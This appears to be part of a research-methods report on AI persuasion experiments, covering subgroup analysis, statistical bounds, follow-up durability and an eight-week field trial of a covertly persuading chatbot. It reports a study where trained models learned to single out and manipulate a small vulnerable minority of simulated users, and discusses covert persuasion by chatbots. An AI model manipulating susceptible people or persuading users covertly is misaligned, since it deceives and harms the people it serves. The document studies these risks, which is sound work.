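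The Behavioural Insights Team tested directly for such carryover. Participants answered questions designed to provoke common errors of judgement, such as sticking with a worse option because they had already paid for it. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced this sunk-cost effect from 29 to 16 percentage points. When everyone then answered similar questions without the AI, there were no significant differences between the groups, so there was no sign that using it had made people better or worse at deciding alone.

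That is only weak evidence against a loss of skill, because participants had used the AI for a few minutes rather than months. One of the two carryover questions tested whether adding a clearly inferior option, or decoy, makes a similar but better one more attractive. In the main experiment, the decoy did not have this effect on the group without AI, so a similar question may not have been a sensitive test. The uneven dropout could also have hidden a difference.

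Researchers therefore have to say which baseline they mean. A hospital considering a new AI system needs to compare it with how its doctors work now, including with any chatbots they already use. To find out what AI has done to medical decisions overall, researchers would need doctors who had never relied on it.

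## Subgroup analysis: who is influenced most

An AI system can have a small average effect because it influences everyone slightly or a few people strongly. Suppose a shopping chatbot raises spending by an average of 30p per customer. This hardly matters if every customer spends 30p more, but it could be serious if one customer in a hundred spends £30 more and the rest spend the same. The average effect measured in a randomised trial would be 30p in both cases.

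### Limits on how many people changed their decision

Suppose 40% of savers without a chatbot open plan A, compared with 50% of savers with one. Let t be the share of savers the chatbot sways towards A, w the share it sways away from A, and a the share who would open A with or without it.

1. Without the chatbot, the savers who open A are those who would open it either way and those whom the chatbot would have put off, so a + w = 40%.
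2. With the chatbot, they are those who would open it either way and those whom the chatbot wins over, so a + t = 50%.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives t − w = 10%.
4. Neither w nor a can be negative. If w is 0%, t is 10%. If a is 0%, w is 40% and t is 50%.

The chatbot therefore swayed between 10% and 50% of savers towards A and between 0% and 40% away from it. A larger trial would measure the 40% and the 50% more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow these ranges.

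Statisticians call such limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. According to *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), they are the tightest available without further assumptions. If we assume that the chatbot put nobody off, t is exactly 10%. The paper describes this assumption as plausible for persuasive messages, though a pushy chatbot could easily put some savers off. The persuasion rate is t divided by the 60% of savers who wouldn't have opened A without the chatbot. Without the assumption, that rate could be anything from 17% to 83%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) recalculated persuasion rates from published studies of voter turnout and found lower bounds below the rates that an earlier review had reported. The earlier rates could still be right, but the data alone don't guarantee effects that large.

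A small average effect can also mean that few people were open to persuasion, as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out. If 95% of savers would open A without a chatbot, even a perfect persuader can't raise that share by more than 5 percentage points. The paper also calculates, among people who acted after receiving a message, the share who acted because of it. In the savings example, this is 20% (10/50) if the chatbot discouraged nobody from opening A.

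Information recorded about each person before a trial can narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest bounds this information allows on the share of people whom a treatment harms. Suppose half the savers leaned towards A at the start and half leaned towards B.

| Savers | Open A without the chatbot | Open A with it | Swayed towards A | Swayed away from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
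| Leaned towards A | 70% | 95% | 25% to 30% | 0% to 5% |
| Leaned towards B | 10% | 5% | 0% to 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Everyone | 40% | 50% | 12.5% to 17.5% | 2.5% to 7.5% |

Only 5% of the savers who leaned towards A failed to open it after using the chatbot, so the chatbot can't have deterred more than 5% of them. Among those who leaned towards B, the share opening A fell by 5 points, so the chatbot must have deterred at least 5% of them. The overall shares are still 40% and 50%, but the possible range for the share of savers deterred from opening A has narrowed from 40 points to 5 and no longer includes zero. The paper also warns that a change with an average effect of zero can still harm a sizeable group.

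### Detecting a rare susceptible group

Suppose a chatbot moves 1% of people by 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

people in each arm, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With s = 25 and d = 0.3, n is about 109,000 per arm, more than the 76,977 people in the largest political persuasion experiments. Adjusting for a first rating that has a correlation of 0.9 with the second would reduce this to about 21,000.

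A statistically significant result would show only that the average change wasn't zero. Researchers couldn't tell from it whether 1% of people had moved by 30 points or everyone had moved by 0.3.

Researchers need far fewer participants if they can find the susceptible people in advance. Suppose a questionnaire flags one person in ten, including everyone who is susceptible.

| Who takes part | Share who are susceptible | Average effect | People per arm |
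|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1% | 0.3 points | 109,000 |
| People the questionnaire flags | 10% | 3 points | 1,100 |
| Only susceptible people | 100% | 30 points | 11 |

Researchers would have to screen about 22,000 people to recruit 2,200 flagged people for two arms, but a short questionnaire costs much less than a conversation and a follow-up. Deliberately recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population is called oversampling. If researchers also test some unflagged people, they can weight each group's results by its share of the population to estimate the population average.

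Oversampling works only if researchers have a good idea of who is susceptible. If the questionnaire flagged people at random, the flagged group would also have an average effect of 0.3 points, and the money spent on screening would be wasted.

### Comparing groups and searching for differences

A trial that is large enough to estimate an average effect is usually too small to compare that effect between groups. With N people split equally between two arms, the standard error of the average effect is 2s/√N. For a group that makes up a share p of the sample, it is 2s/√(pN). The variance of the difference between that group's effect and everyone else's is the sum of their two variances:

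4s²/(pN) + 4s²/((1 − p)N) = (4s²/N) × 1/(p(1 − p))

Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of the sample, and the effect on that group differs from the effect on everyone else by as much as the average effect. Detecting that difference takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many people as detecting the average effect. This is 4 times as many when the group is half the sample, 11 times when it is a tenth, and 101 times when it is a hundredth. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, each of these numbers is four times as large.

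In Lin and colleagues' Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, an AI arguing for legalisation raised support among 99 strong opponents by 14.8 points, and an AI arguing against it lowered support among 209 strong supporters by 5.6 points. Both effects were statistically significant (p = 0.001). By a rough calculation, the gap between them is 9.3 points with a margin of error of 9.3, so the evidence that opponents were easier to move is borderline. The AI also argued opposite cases to the two groups, so the arguments for legalisation may simply have been better.

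A related mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* divided persuadees in 14 ways, such as by demographic group, political views and psychological traits, which produced 49 subgroups. The AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of them. This doesn't mean the AI had no lead in the other four, because those subgroups may have been too small for a lead to reach significance.

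Testing many subgroup differences makes false positives more likely. If none of 14 characteristics made any difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the characteristics they will test (the prespecified moderators) before they see the data, which prevents them from testing many and reporting only the best. They can also correct for the number of tests, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

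1. Put the 14 p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14 = 0.0036, the next with 0.05 × 2/14 = 0.0071, and so on up to 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is below its limit. Accept that result and every result above it in the list.

If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5% or less. The stricter Bonferroni correction would use a p-value threshold of 0.0036 for all 14 tests, which makes even one false finding unlikely but misses more real differences.

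Researchers who don't know which characteristics matter can use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides participants by characteristics such as age or income, choosing divisions that make the treatment effect differ most between the resulting groups. Averaging over the trees gives an estimated effect for a person with any given set of characteristics. A forest can find combinations of characteristics that nobody thought to specify, but it can also fit chance patterns, so researchers should test its predictions on people whose data it hasn't used.

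### People who already agree and people who don't

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested 14 characteristics and found that two significantly affected the AI's lead over humans after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction: the persuadee's starting opinion and prior knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 pp among people who began at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more.

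These results measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. If the AI moves younger people by 20 points and older people by 8, while human persuaders move them by 14 and 2 points respectively, the AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, even though it influences younger people much more. A similar lead across 45 subgroups is therefore weak evidence that the AI affects everybody equally.

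Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people would have switched to supporting it without any persuasion, so the 48% overstates the AI's effect. This should largely cancel out in the 16.5-percentage-point difference between the AI and the humans.

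Which group is most persuadable can also depend on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect on signing came mainly from existing supporters, but the effect on opinion came mainly from people who didn't yet support the cause. A robustness check suggested that the limits of the rating scale didn't explain this exploratory result. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore target different people from one that wants to win over opponents.

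Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern before the 2024 American election. Talking with an AI that favoured their own candidate, rather than one that favoured the opponent, raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale and Harris supporters' by 2.1. The effect was larger among people who weren't already certain to vote, at 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

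Dividing people by their first answer can bring back regression to the mean. In Canada, Carney supporters who first rated their likelihood of voting below 100 rose by 5.4 points after talking with the pro-Carney AI, and those who started at 100 fell by 1.2 points. Ratings below 100 tend to drift up and ratings of 100 can only go down, so these changes don't show that the AI mobilised the doubtful and discouraged the committed. Across all starting ratings, Carney supporters who talked with the pro-Carney AI differed from those who talked with its rival by only 0.5 points, which wasn't significant.

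### Personality, age and trust in AI

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the StP-II, a psychological questionnaire designed to measure how easily a person is persuaded, predicts who will follow an AI's advice. In three experiments, students at an American university answered factual and reasoning questions, got advice on five of them and answered those five again. Most of the advice came in conversations with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

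Within each experiment, the scale predicted persuasion only weakly and inconsistently. Across all three, someone one standard deviation above average on the scale was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. Of its ten parts, only need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, still predicted persuasion after correction for multiple tests, with low scorers easier to persuade. This result was significant for changes in confidence (p = 0.009) but just missed significance for changes of answer (p = 0.054). Students who considered themselves experienced in physics, logic or probability were no more resistant to persuasion about those subjects.

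The students filled in the questionnaire at the end, so changing their answers during the experiment may have led some to describe themselves as more persuadable. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so the scale may partly identify people who change their answers easily, whether or not an AI argues with them.

People's confidence about the particular question seems to have mattered more than their personality. Across the conversations with AI advisers that Jones and colleagues analysed, including some from a fourth experiment, the predicted chance of talking someone out of a correct answer was 82% if the person was 50% confident and 60% if the person was 90% confident. This 22-point gap is much larger than the gap of roughly 8 points between people one standard deviation above and below average on the StP-II. A student could be much harder to mislead about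 probability than about physics, so a single label such as "susceptible" may not describe anyone well.

Lin and colleagues used causal forests to search for susceptible voters. They built the forests from 19 characteristics of Canadian participants and 18 of Polish participants, then estimated the effects on people whose data they hadn't used to build them. In Canada, the forest used trust in AI the most, and participants who had more trust in AI were influenced more. In Poland, it used age the most, and older participants were influenced less.

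These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the leading characteristic differed between the two countries. The ranking is based on how often and how early the trees split on a characteristic, so it isn't a significance test. The researchers also didn't randomly assign trust. People who trust AI may also be more interested in new ideas or less attached to a party, so lowering their trust wouldn't necessarily make them harder to influence. The two results are most useful as hypotheses for a new experiment that specifies trust and age in advance as the characteristics to test.

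### Differences between countries

Google DeepMind's manipulation study found that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the 12 comparisons in the study's table (its text gives nine of 14). Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health tasks, such as signing a petition, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

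Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, but these tests don't show that the AI's effect differed between countries. They combine everyone in a country, including the people who only read flip cards. Suppose 50% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards and 56% sign after talking with the AI, while the figures for Britons are 30% and 36%. Indians sign more often, but in both countries the AI raises the signing rate by 6 percentage points over the cards. A test of whether the AI's effect differs would compare those two increases.

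The tasks also differed between countries. Each country had its own policies and investment funds, and the bonus that people could give up was £3 in the UK policy task and ₹180 in India, so a difference in donations could reflect the petition or the size of the bonus as much as the people themselves.

### Do people respond much alike?

Some political scientists think people generally differ little in how easily they are persuaded. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock draws on many survey experiments to argue that when people on opposite sides of an issue receive the same information, their opinions move in the same direction and by similar amounts. He and two colleagues had earlier run 59 experiments on political advertisements and found that the ads had small effects regardless of who watched them.

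Some of the AI evidence fits this view. In Canada, the choice of AI moved candidate preference by 10.0 points, and this effect changed by only 1.1 points (interval −1.5 to 3.7) for each standard deviation in people's starting preference. Supporters of the two candidates seem to have responded about equally to the AI's aim.

Others worry about a small minority who are much easier to influence. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from users simulated by language models. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the trained models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The experiment couldn't measure how many real people are vulnerable, but it showed that training can produce a model that treats a small minority differently. A test on typical users could easily miss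 this.

Both views could be right, because Coppock's evidence mostly compares the averages of large groups. If 1% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans are susceptible, and each of those people moves up by 30 points, both parties' averages rise by 0.3 points and the lines are parallel. The parallel pattern rules out large differences in how the two parties respond on average, but not in how individuals within a party respond.

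Unlike an advertisement that gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can tailor what it says, flattering one person and frightening another. In the political experiments described earlier, giving the AI personal information about participants added only 0.4 percentage points to its effect, which suggests that tailoring makes little difference to most people. But the same average could also come from no effect on 98% of people and a 20-point effect on the other 2%. To find out, researchers would have to identify, before the experiment, people who are likely to be vulnerable, and test enough of them to compare the average effect on them with the average effect on everyone else.

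### People whom online studies miss

Paid online samples leave out many of the people who may be most at risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recruited adults fluent in English through the survey company Prolific and excluded those who failed an engagement check. Children couldn't take part, and people with dementia or in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to join a survey panel.

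Jones and colleagues excluded 48 of the 486 people who completed their third experiment for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. Such exclusions remove careless answers but may also remove people who find it hard to concentrate, and nobody knows whether an AI influences those people more or less than others.

Weighting can correct some imbalances. If pensioners' share of a sample is half their share of the population, researchers can count each one twice. But the pensioners who do online surveys may be unusually comfortable with computers, and counting them twice won't make the sample represent those who aren't. Researchers also can't give extra weight to people who never take part. If the susceptible 1% are only a tenth as likely as others to join a study, they make up about 0.1% of its participants. The average effect in the study falls to 0.03 points, and detecting it would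 take nearly 11 million people per arm.

### Testing people who are most at risk

Oversampling vulnerable people solves the statistical problem but creates an ethical one, because the people who would provide the most information are also the ones the experiment could hurt most. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, an influential 1979 American statement of research ethics, as a reason not to cause real harm. The report also calls for extra protection for people who are less able to decide for themselves.

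But excluding such people can also put them at risk. A developer that tests a chatbot only on healthy, attentive adults and then releases it to everybody moves the risk from a supervised study, where somebody could intervene, to ordinary use, where perhaps nobody will notice. According to the same report, the benefits and burdens of research should be distributed fairly, which is an argument against leaving a group unstudied as well as against exploiting it.

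Informed consent is difficult because warning people about manipulation may change how they respond to it. Jones and colleagues told students beforehand that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation at the end. This is reasonable when the deception concerns a physics puzzle. But if a chatbot has strengthened a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, he may not accept the explanation, and may even see it as part of the plot.

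A safer design would randomly assign vulnerable people who already use a chatbot to either its ordinary version or one with extra safeguards. No participant would face more risk than in normal use, a clinician could monitor the conversations, and the researchers could stop the trial early if one version was clearly doing harm. The difference between the groups would show whether the safeguards work for the people who need them most, but not how the chatbot changes people's decisions compared with having no chatbot.

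Good evidence about who is susceptible could also help people who want to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of the transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. A validated questionnaire for finding the most persuadable 1% of people would pose a similar risk, since a fraudster could use it to choose victims.

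## Follow-up surveys: how long the effects last

Most of the effects described so far come from questions that people answered minutes after a conversation. To find out how much of an effect lasts, researchers contact both groups again weeks or months later and repeat the questions. The durability of the effect is the share that remains:

durability = (AI group's later average − control group's later average) / (AI group's immediate average − control group's immediate average)

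The share of an effect that lasts should be calculated using only the people who answered the later survey, for both the immediate and the later effect. If the immediate effect was 10 points for all participants but 12 for those who returned, and the later effect was 6 points, then half of the effect lasted among those who returned. Dividing by the figure for all participants would give 60%.

### Why the control group has to return too

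A follow-up survey needs to include the people who didn't use the AI as well as those who did, because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose savers rate plan A from 0 to 100, a chatbot promotes it to half of them, and two weeks later the plan's provider raises its interest rate. The higher rate could raise ratings in both groups, so surveying only the chatbot group again could hide how much of the chatbot's effect had faded.

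| Group | Before | Just after the chat | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 | 60 | 58 |
| Control | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Effect of the chatbot | – | 10 | 3 |

Only 30% of the chatbot's effect lasted. The chatbot group's ratings first rose by 10 points and are still 8 points above where they started, but the better interest rate would have raised them by 5 points anyway. Comparing the group only with its own starting point would suggest that 80% of the effect lasted. If bad news had instead lowered everyone's ratings by 5 points, the chatbot group would be at 48, 2 points below where it started, and the effect would seem to be gone even though 30% of it remained.

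### Results from one month to ten months

Four of the five research projects in the table measured political opinions. The fifth, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), measured belief in conspiracy theories.

| Source and treatment | Interval | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, chat on one of ten issues | 1 month | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% (24 to 48) |
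| Hackenburg and colleagues, chat on one of nearly 700 issues | 1 month | 9.0 pp | 3.8 pp | 42% (32 to 52) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, written message | 1 month | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% (23 to 76) |
| Lin and colleagues, chat about a candidate | 1 month | 2.9 points | about 1 point | about a third |
| Chen and colleagues, chat | 5 weeks | 0.363 scale points | 0.206 scale points | 57% (38 to 76) |
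| Chen and colleagues, video | 5 weeks | 0.349 scale points | 0.196 scale points | 56% (33 to 80) |
| Costello and colleagues, chat | 2 months | 16.8 points | no significant change | close to 100% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI | median 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% (3 to 26) |

The brackets give rough 95% intervals. A share is less certain than either of the effects behind it, because errors in both affect it. If D is the share kept and the two errors are independent, its standard error is about

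√(SE of later effect² + D² × SE of immediate effect²) / immediate effect

For the chatbot tested by Chen and colleagues, this is √(0.032² + 0.57² × 0.027²) / 0.363, or about 10 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared only people who had answered both surveys. GPT-4o's immediate effect across the whole experiment was 8.4 pp, so the people who returned had been about as easy to persuade as the rest. The conversation was initially 2.9 pp more persuasive than the static written message, but a month later its lead was only 0.1 pp, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The lead would have shrunk to about 1 pp even if both effects had faded at the same rate, so this is weak evidence that the effect of conversation fades faster. Still, a campaign that wants opinions to hold for a month may gain little by using a GPT-4o conversation instead of a written message.

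The figure of a third for the election experiments comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that uses it to answer critics who might expect such shifts to be volatile. The table applies it to the 2.9-point gap in the American presidential experiment. That gap was between voters who talked with opposing AIs, so how long it lasted can't show whether the shift towards one candidate faded faster than the shift towards the other.

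Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue to some participants that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. By the follow-up survey, the chatbot and the teacher's video had each kept slightly over half of their effect on support for such policies, measured on a five-point scale. The chatbot told some people it was human and others that it was an AI, but this made no detectable difference in either the first survey or the follow-up.

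*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, a September 2026 survey of its persuadees. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 of them answered again, about 69%. The AI's effect was 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' effect was 5%, but the interval for the human figure runs from below zero to 26%, so the two percentages could easily be equal. The follow-up gave no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though the researchers had some reason to expect that it would. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and earlier research found that opinions formed with less scrutiny tend not to last. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, which gave them more freedom in how to analyse the results.

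### The conspiracy experiment and its correction

The conspiracy result differs from the others in how long it lasted. Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, in much the same design as their later experiments, described earlier. Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's. Ten days and two months later, their ratings had not changed significantly from those they gave just after the conversation.

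The team has since corrected the data behind these original figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Science issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. In a notice for the journal's publisher, Meagan Phelan wrote that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The effect therefore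 looks solid, but the share that lasted may differ from the original estimate.

### Whether one decay curve fits

If political effects lost 60% of their strength every month, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far below the 14% that remained in the longest follow-up. An effect that faded at a constant rate to 14% after ten months would retain 82% of its strength after one month, about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Either fading slows down after the first few weeks, or the experiments differ in some way that affects how long the effects last.

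The AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories had faded less after two months than its effect on political opinions had after one, so no single decay curve can fit every result. One possible reason is that people hear new arguments about immigration or tax every week, but may seldom hear a reply to what the AI told them about the moon landing. In the political experiments, between about a third and 57% of the effect remained after four or five weeks, and the intervals are wide enough for chance to explain much of the spread. Because the studies used different topics, models and participants, comparing their results can't show which of these matters.

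Two measurements can't determine the shape of the decay, even within one experiment. If an effect falls from 10 points to 4 after one month, at least three curves fit both measurements exactly.

| Curve | After a week | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate: 10 × 0.4ᵗ | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.001 |
| Slowing rate: 10 / (1 + t)^1.32 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
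| Permanent part: 3.5 + 6.5 × (1/13)ᵗ | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

These curves are nearly impossible to tell apart in the first week, but they imply very different effects on an election ten months away. A third measurement would help, though repeated questions may themselves make an opinion last longer by reminding people of their previous answer. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning each participant to a single follow-up date. The September 2026 survey reached people about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. But the third experiment also used different AI models and human persuaders, so the two intervals don't establish the shape of the curve either.

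### When some people don't come back

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants choose whether to answer a later survey. Only 3,412 of the 5,198 participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues returned after five weeks. If people who felt pestered by a chatbot ignore the invitation, the remaining chatbot group will look more persuaded than the full group would have.

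Reweighting can correct for differences that researchers have recorded. Suppose half the savers in each group are over 60, and a month later the chatbot's effect on the share preferring plan A is 10 pp among these older savers and 2 pp among younger ones, for an average of 6 pp. If 80% of the older savers return but only 40% of the younger ones, the older savers make up two thirds of the sample, and the estimate rises to 7.3 pp. Counting each older returner 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each younger one 1/0.4 = 2.5 times brings it back to 6 pp. Reweighting can't correct for differences nobody recorded, such as how annoyed people were.

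Bounding asks how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 savers, and a month later the follow-up gives these results.

| Group | Returned | Prefer plan A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 800 | 440 | 55% |
| Control | 700 | 315 | 45% |

1. The apparent effect is 10 pp, but the chatbot group has 100 extra returners who may have come back only because of the chatbot.
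2. If all 100 prefer plan A, removing them leaves 340 out of 700, or 48.6%, and the effect is 3.6 pp.
3. If none of them does, removing them leaves 440 out of 700, or 62.9%, and the effect is 17.9 pp.

The effect on savers who would have returned whichever group they were in is therefore between 3.6 and 17.9 pp, apart from sampling error. These limits, which economists call Lee bounds, depend on the assumption that the chatbot didn't discourage anyone from returning. Without that assumption, or any about how the missing savers would have answered, the effect on all 2,000 savers could be anywhere from −17.5 to +32.5 pp.

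In the September 2026 follow-up, people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead remained under both reweighting and bounding. These results support the AI's 1.5 pp lead over humans more directly than its 1.9 pp effect relative to the control group, which also depends on who returned from that group. Costello and colleagues used a simpler check, assuming that the 14% of participants who hadn't returned had gone back to their original belief. The estimated effect was still 12.7 points (interval 9.5 to 15.9). Their assumption is cautious but not the worst case, since some of those people could have come to believe their theory more strongly than before.

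### What persistence implies about honest answers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that careless answering and a wish to please the researchers (a demand effect) can't easily explain effects that last for months. The argument about carelessness is convincing, because people who click at random do so in both groups, which adds noise but doesn't create a lasting gap between the groups. The argument about demand effects is good but less complete. Few people would keep up a polite answer for ten months, or even remember it, but after one month some may recognise the survey and repeat their earlier rating to seem consistent.

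Persistence is also evidence of real opinion change only for the part of the effect that lasted. By the follow-up, about 11 of the AI's original 12.9 points had disappeared, which could be due to forgetting or to politeness that wore off. But the experiments described earlier suggest that demand effects usually add a few points at most, so most of the 11 points were probably real changes of opinion that didn't last.

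### Brief effects and repeated ones

An effect that fades within a week can still have lasting consequences. If a chatbot talks Ana into a savings plan that locks up her money for five years, the money stays locked up even if she no longer likes the plan a month later. Similarly, if a voter changes her mind on the eve of an election, her vote still counts even if she changes it back the next day.

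In the donation experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversations and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pp of the bonus, compared with 14.7 pp the first time. The interval was −2.2 to 5.0 pp, so up to about a third of the original lead could have survived. Even if the effect faded, the charity kept the money from the first round. The second round also isn't a pure test of fading, because people who gave in the first round may feel that they have done their share.

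Repeated conversations might also sustain or increase an effect. Suppose each monthly chat adds 9 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next. The effect eventually swings between 6 points just before a chat and 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points just after. If later chats remind people of arguments they have already heard, each may only bring the effect back to 9 points, and it will swing between 3.6 and 9.

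Experiments with a single conversation on each subject can't show which of these is closer to the truth. In the quiz experiment described earlier, the AI's advantage over human persuaders shrank over repeated interactions, which gives reason to doubt that effects simply add up. A direct test would randomly assign people to one, two or four conversations on the same subject and measure everyone's opinion a month after the last one. But paid participants may not put up with four conversations about the minimum wage, so part of the evidence has to come from people who regularly use an AI for their own reasons, as in an eight-week field experiment.

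## Field experiments in ordinary use

In a field experiment, people use a chatbot for whatever they like while researchers randomly vary an aspect of its behavior. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) did this with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

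| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

The open conversation matters as much to the design as the covert chatbot does. A single open conversation greatly changed similar people's views on the same policy. Without that comparison, the covert chatbot's result could be explained by unusually stubborn participants or a policy on which nobody changes their mind.

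The covert chatbot always argued against a person's earlier view. In the moral values study, a rule like this made regression to the mean look like persuasion. It causes no bias here, because people with the unmodified chatbot would drift back towards the average in the same way. The comparison measures how political views change when a chatbot covertly argues against them, but not how they change over eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, because every participant had a chatbot.

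By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with no effect, but the experiment could also have missed an effect of up to about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation. The calculation assumes three equal groups and no dropouts, which gives the difference between two groups a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The margin falls to about 0.05 if the researchers adjust for a first rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the last. The 0.12 limit uses the wider margin, which dropouts would widen somewhat.

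An effect of 1 percentage point could still matter if a chatbot had enough users. Suppose a developer covertly promoted one side of a policy to 50 million people, half of whom opposed it. Persuading 1% of those opponents would change 250,000 minds. A campaign would struggle to get 50 million people to talk to its own chatbot, but the developer of a popular one already has them as users.

The fading of effects over time explains only part of the gap between the two treatments. Some of the covert arguments may have come weeks before the last survey, while the open conversation came at the end. In the follow-up surveys described earlier, political effects kept about a third to 57% of their size after about a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would be about 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations a month later, more than three times the covert effect.

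### How often the subject came up

The covert chatbot could argue about the policy only when a user mentioned it. A small average effect could therefore mean that covert arguments hardly work, or that few people received one. If people who never raised the subject were unaffected, the average effect on those who did raise it is the overall average, 0.034, divided by their share of the group.

| Share of users who raised the subject | Average effect on those users |
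|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 standard deviations |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, the covert arguments work about as well as the open conversation, and the chatbot has little effect only because people mostly talk to it about something else. In that case, the risk grows as people ask chatbots more political questions. If covert arguments are weak instead, the risk stays low even if people start asking about politics every day.

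Researchers can separate these possibilities using the chat logs. The covert and unmodified chatbots behave identically until the subject first comes up, so people who raise it with one are comparable with people who raise it with the other. Comparing these two groups gives the effect of covert persuasion on the users it reached. Comparing users who raised the subject with users of the same chatbot who didn't would be a mistake, because people who ask about economic policy probably have different views on it from people who don't.

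Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment supports this well for a chatbot that discusses a subject only when it comes up. However, it tested only one economic policy. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the subject would also reach more people, though it would be easier to notice.

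### Being assigned and being reached

Of the two steps in persuasion that Chen and colleagues distinguish, receiving a message and accepting it, most survey experiments measure only acceptance. A campaign with a list of voters needs to know what happens to the whole list:

effect of assignment = share reached × effect on the people reached

The effect of assignment, often called the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcomes between everyone on the list and a comparable group that the campaign didn't contact. The formula assumes that trying to contact people has no effect on those the campaign fails to reach.

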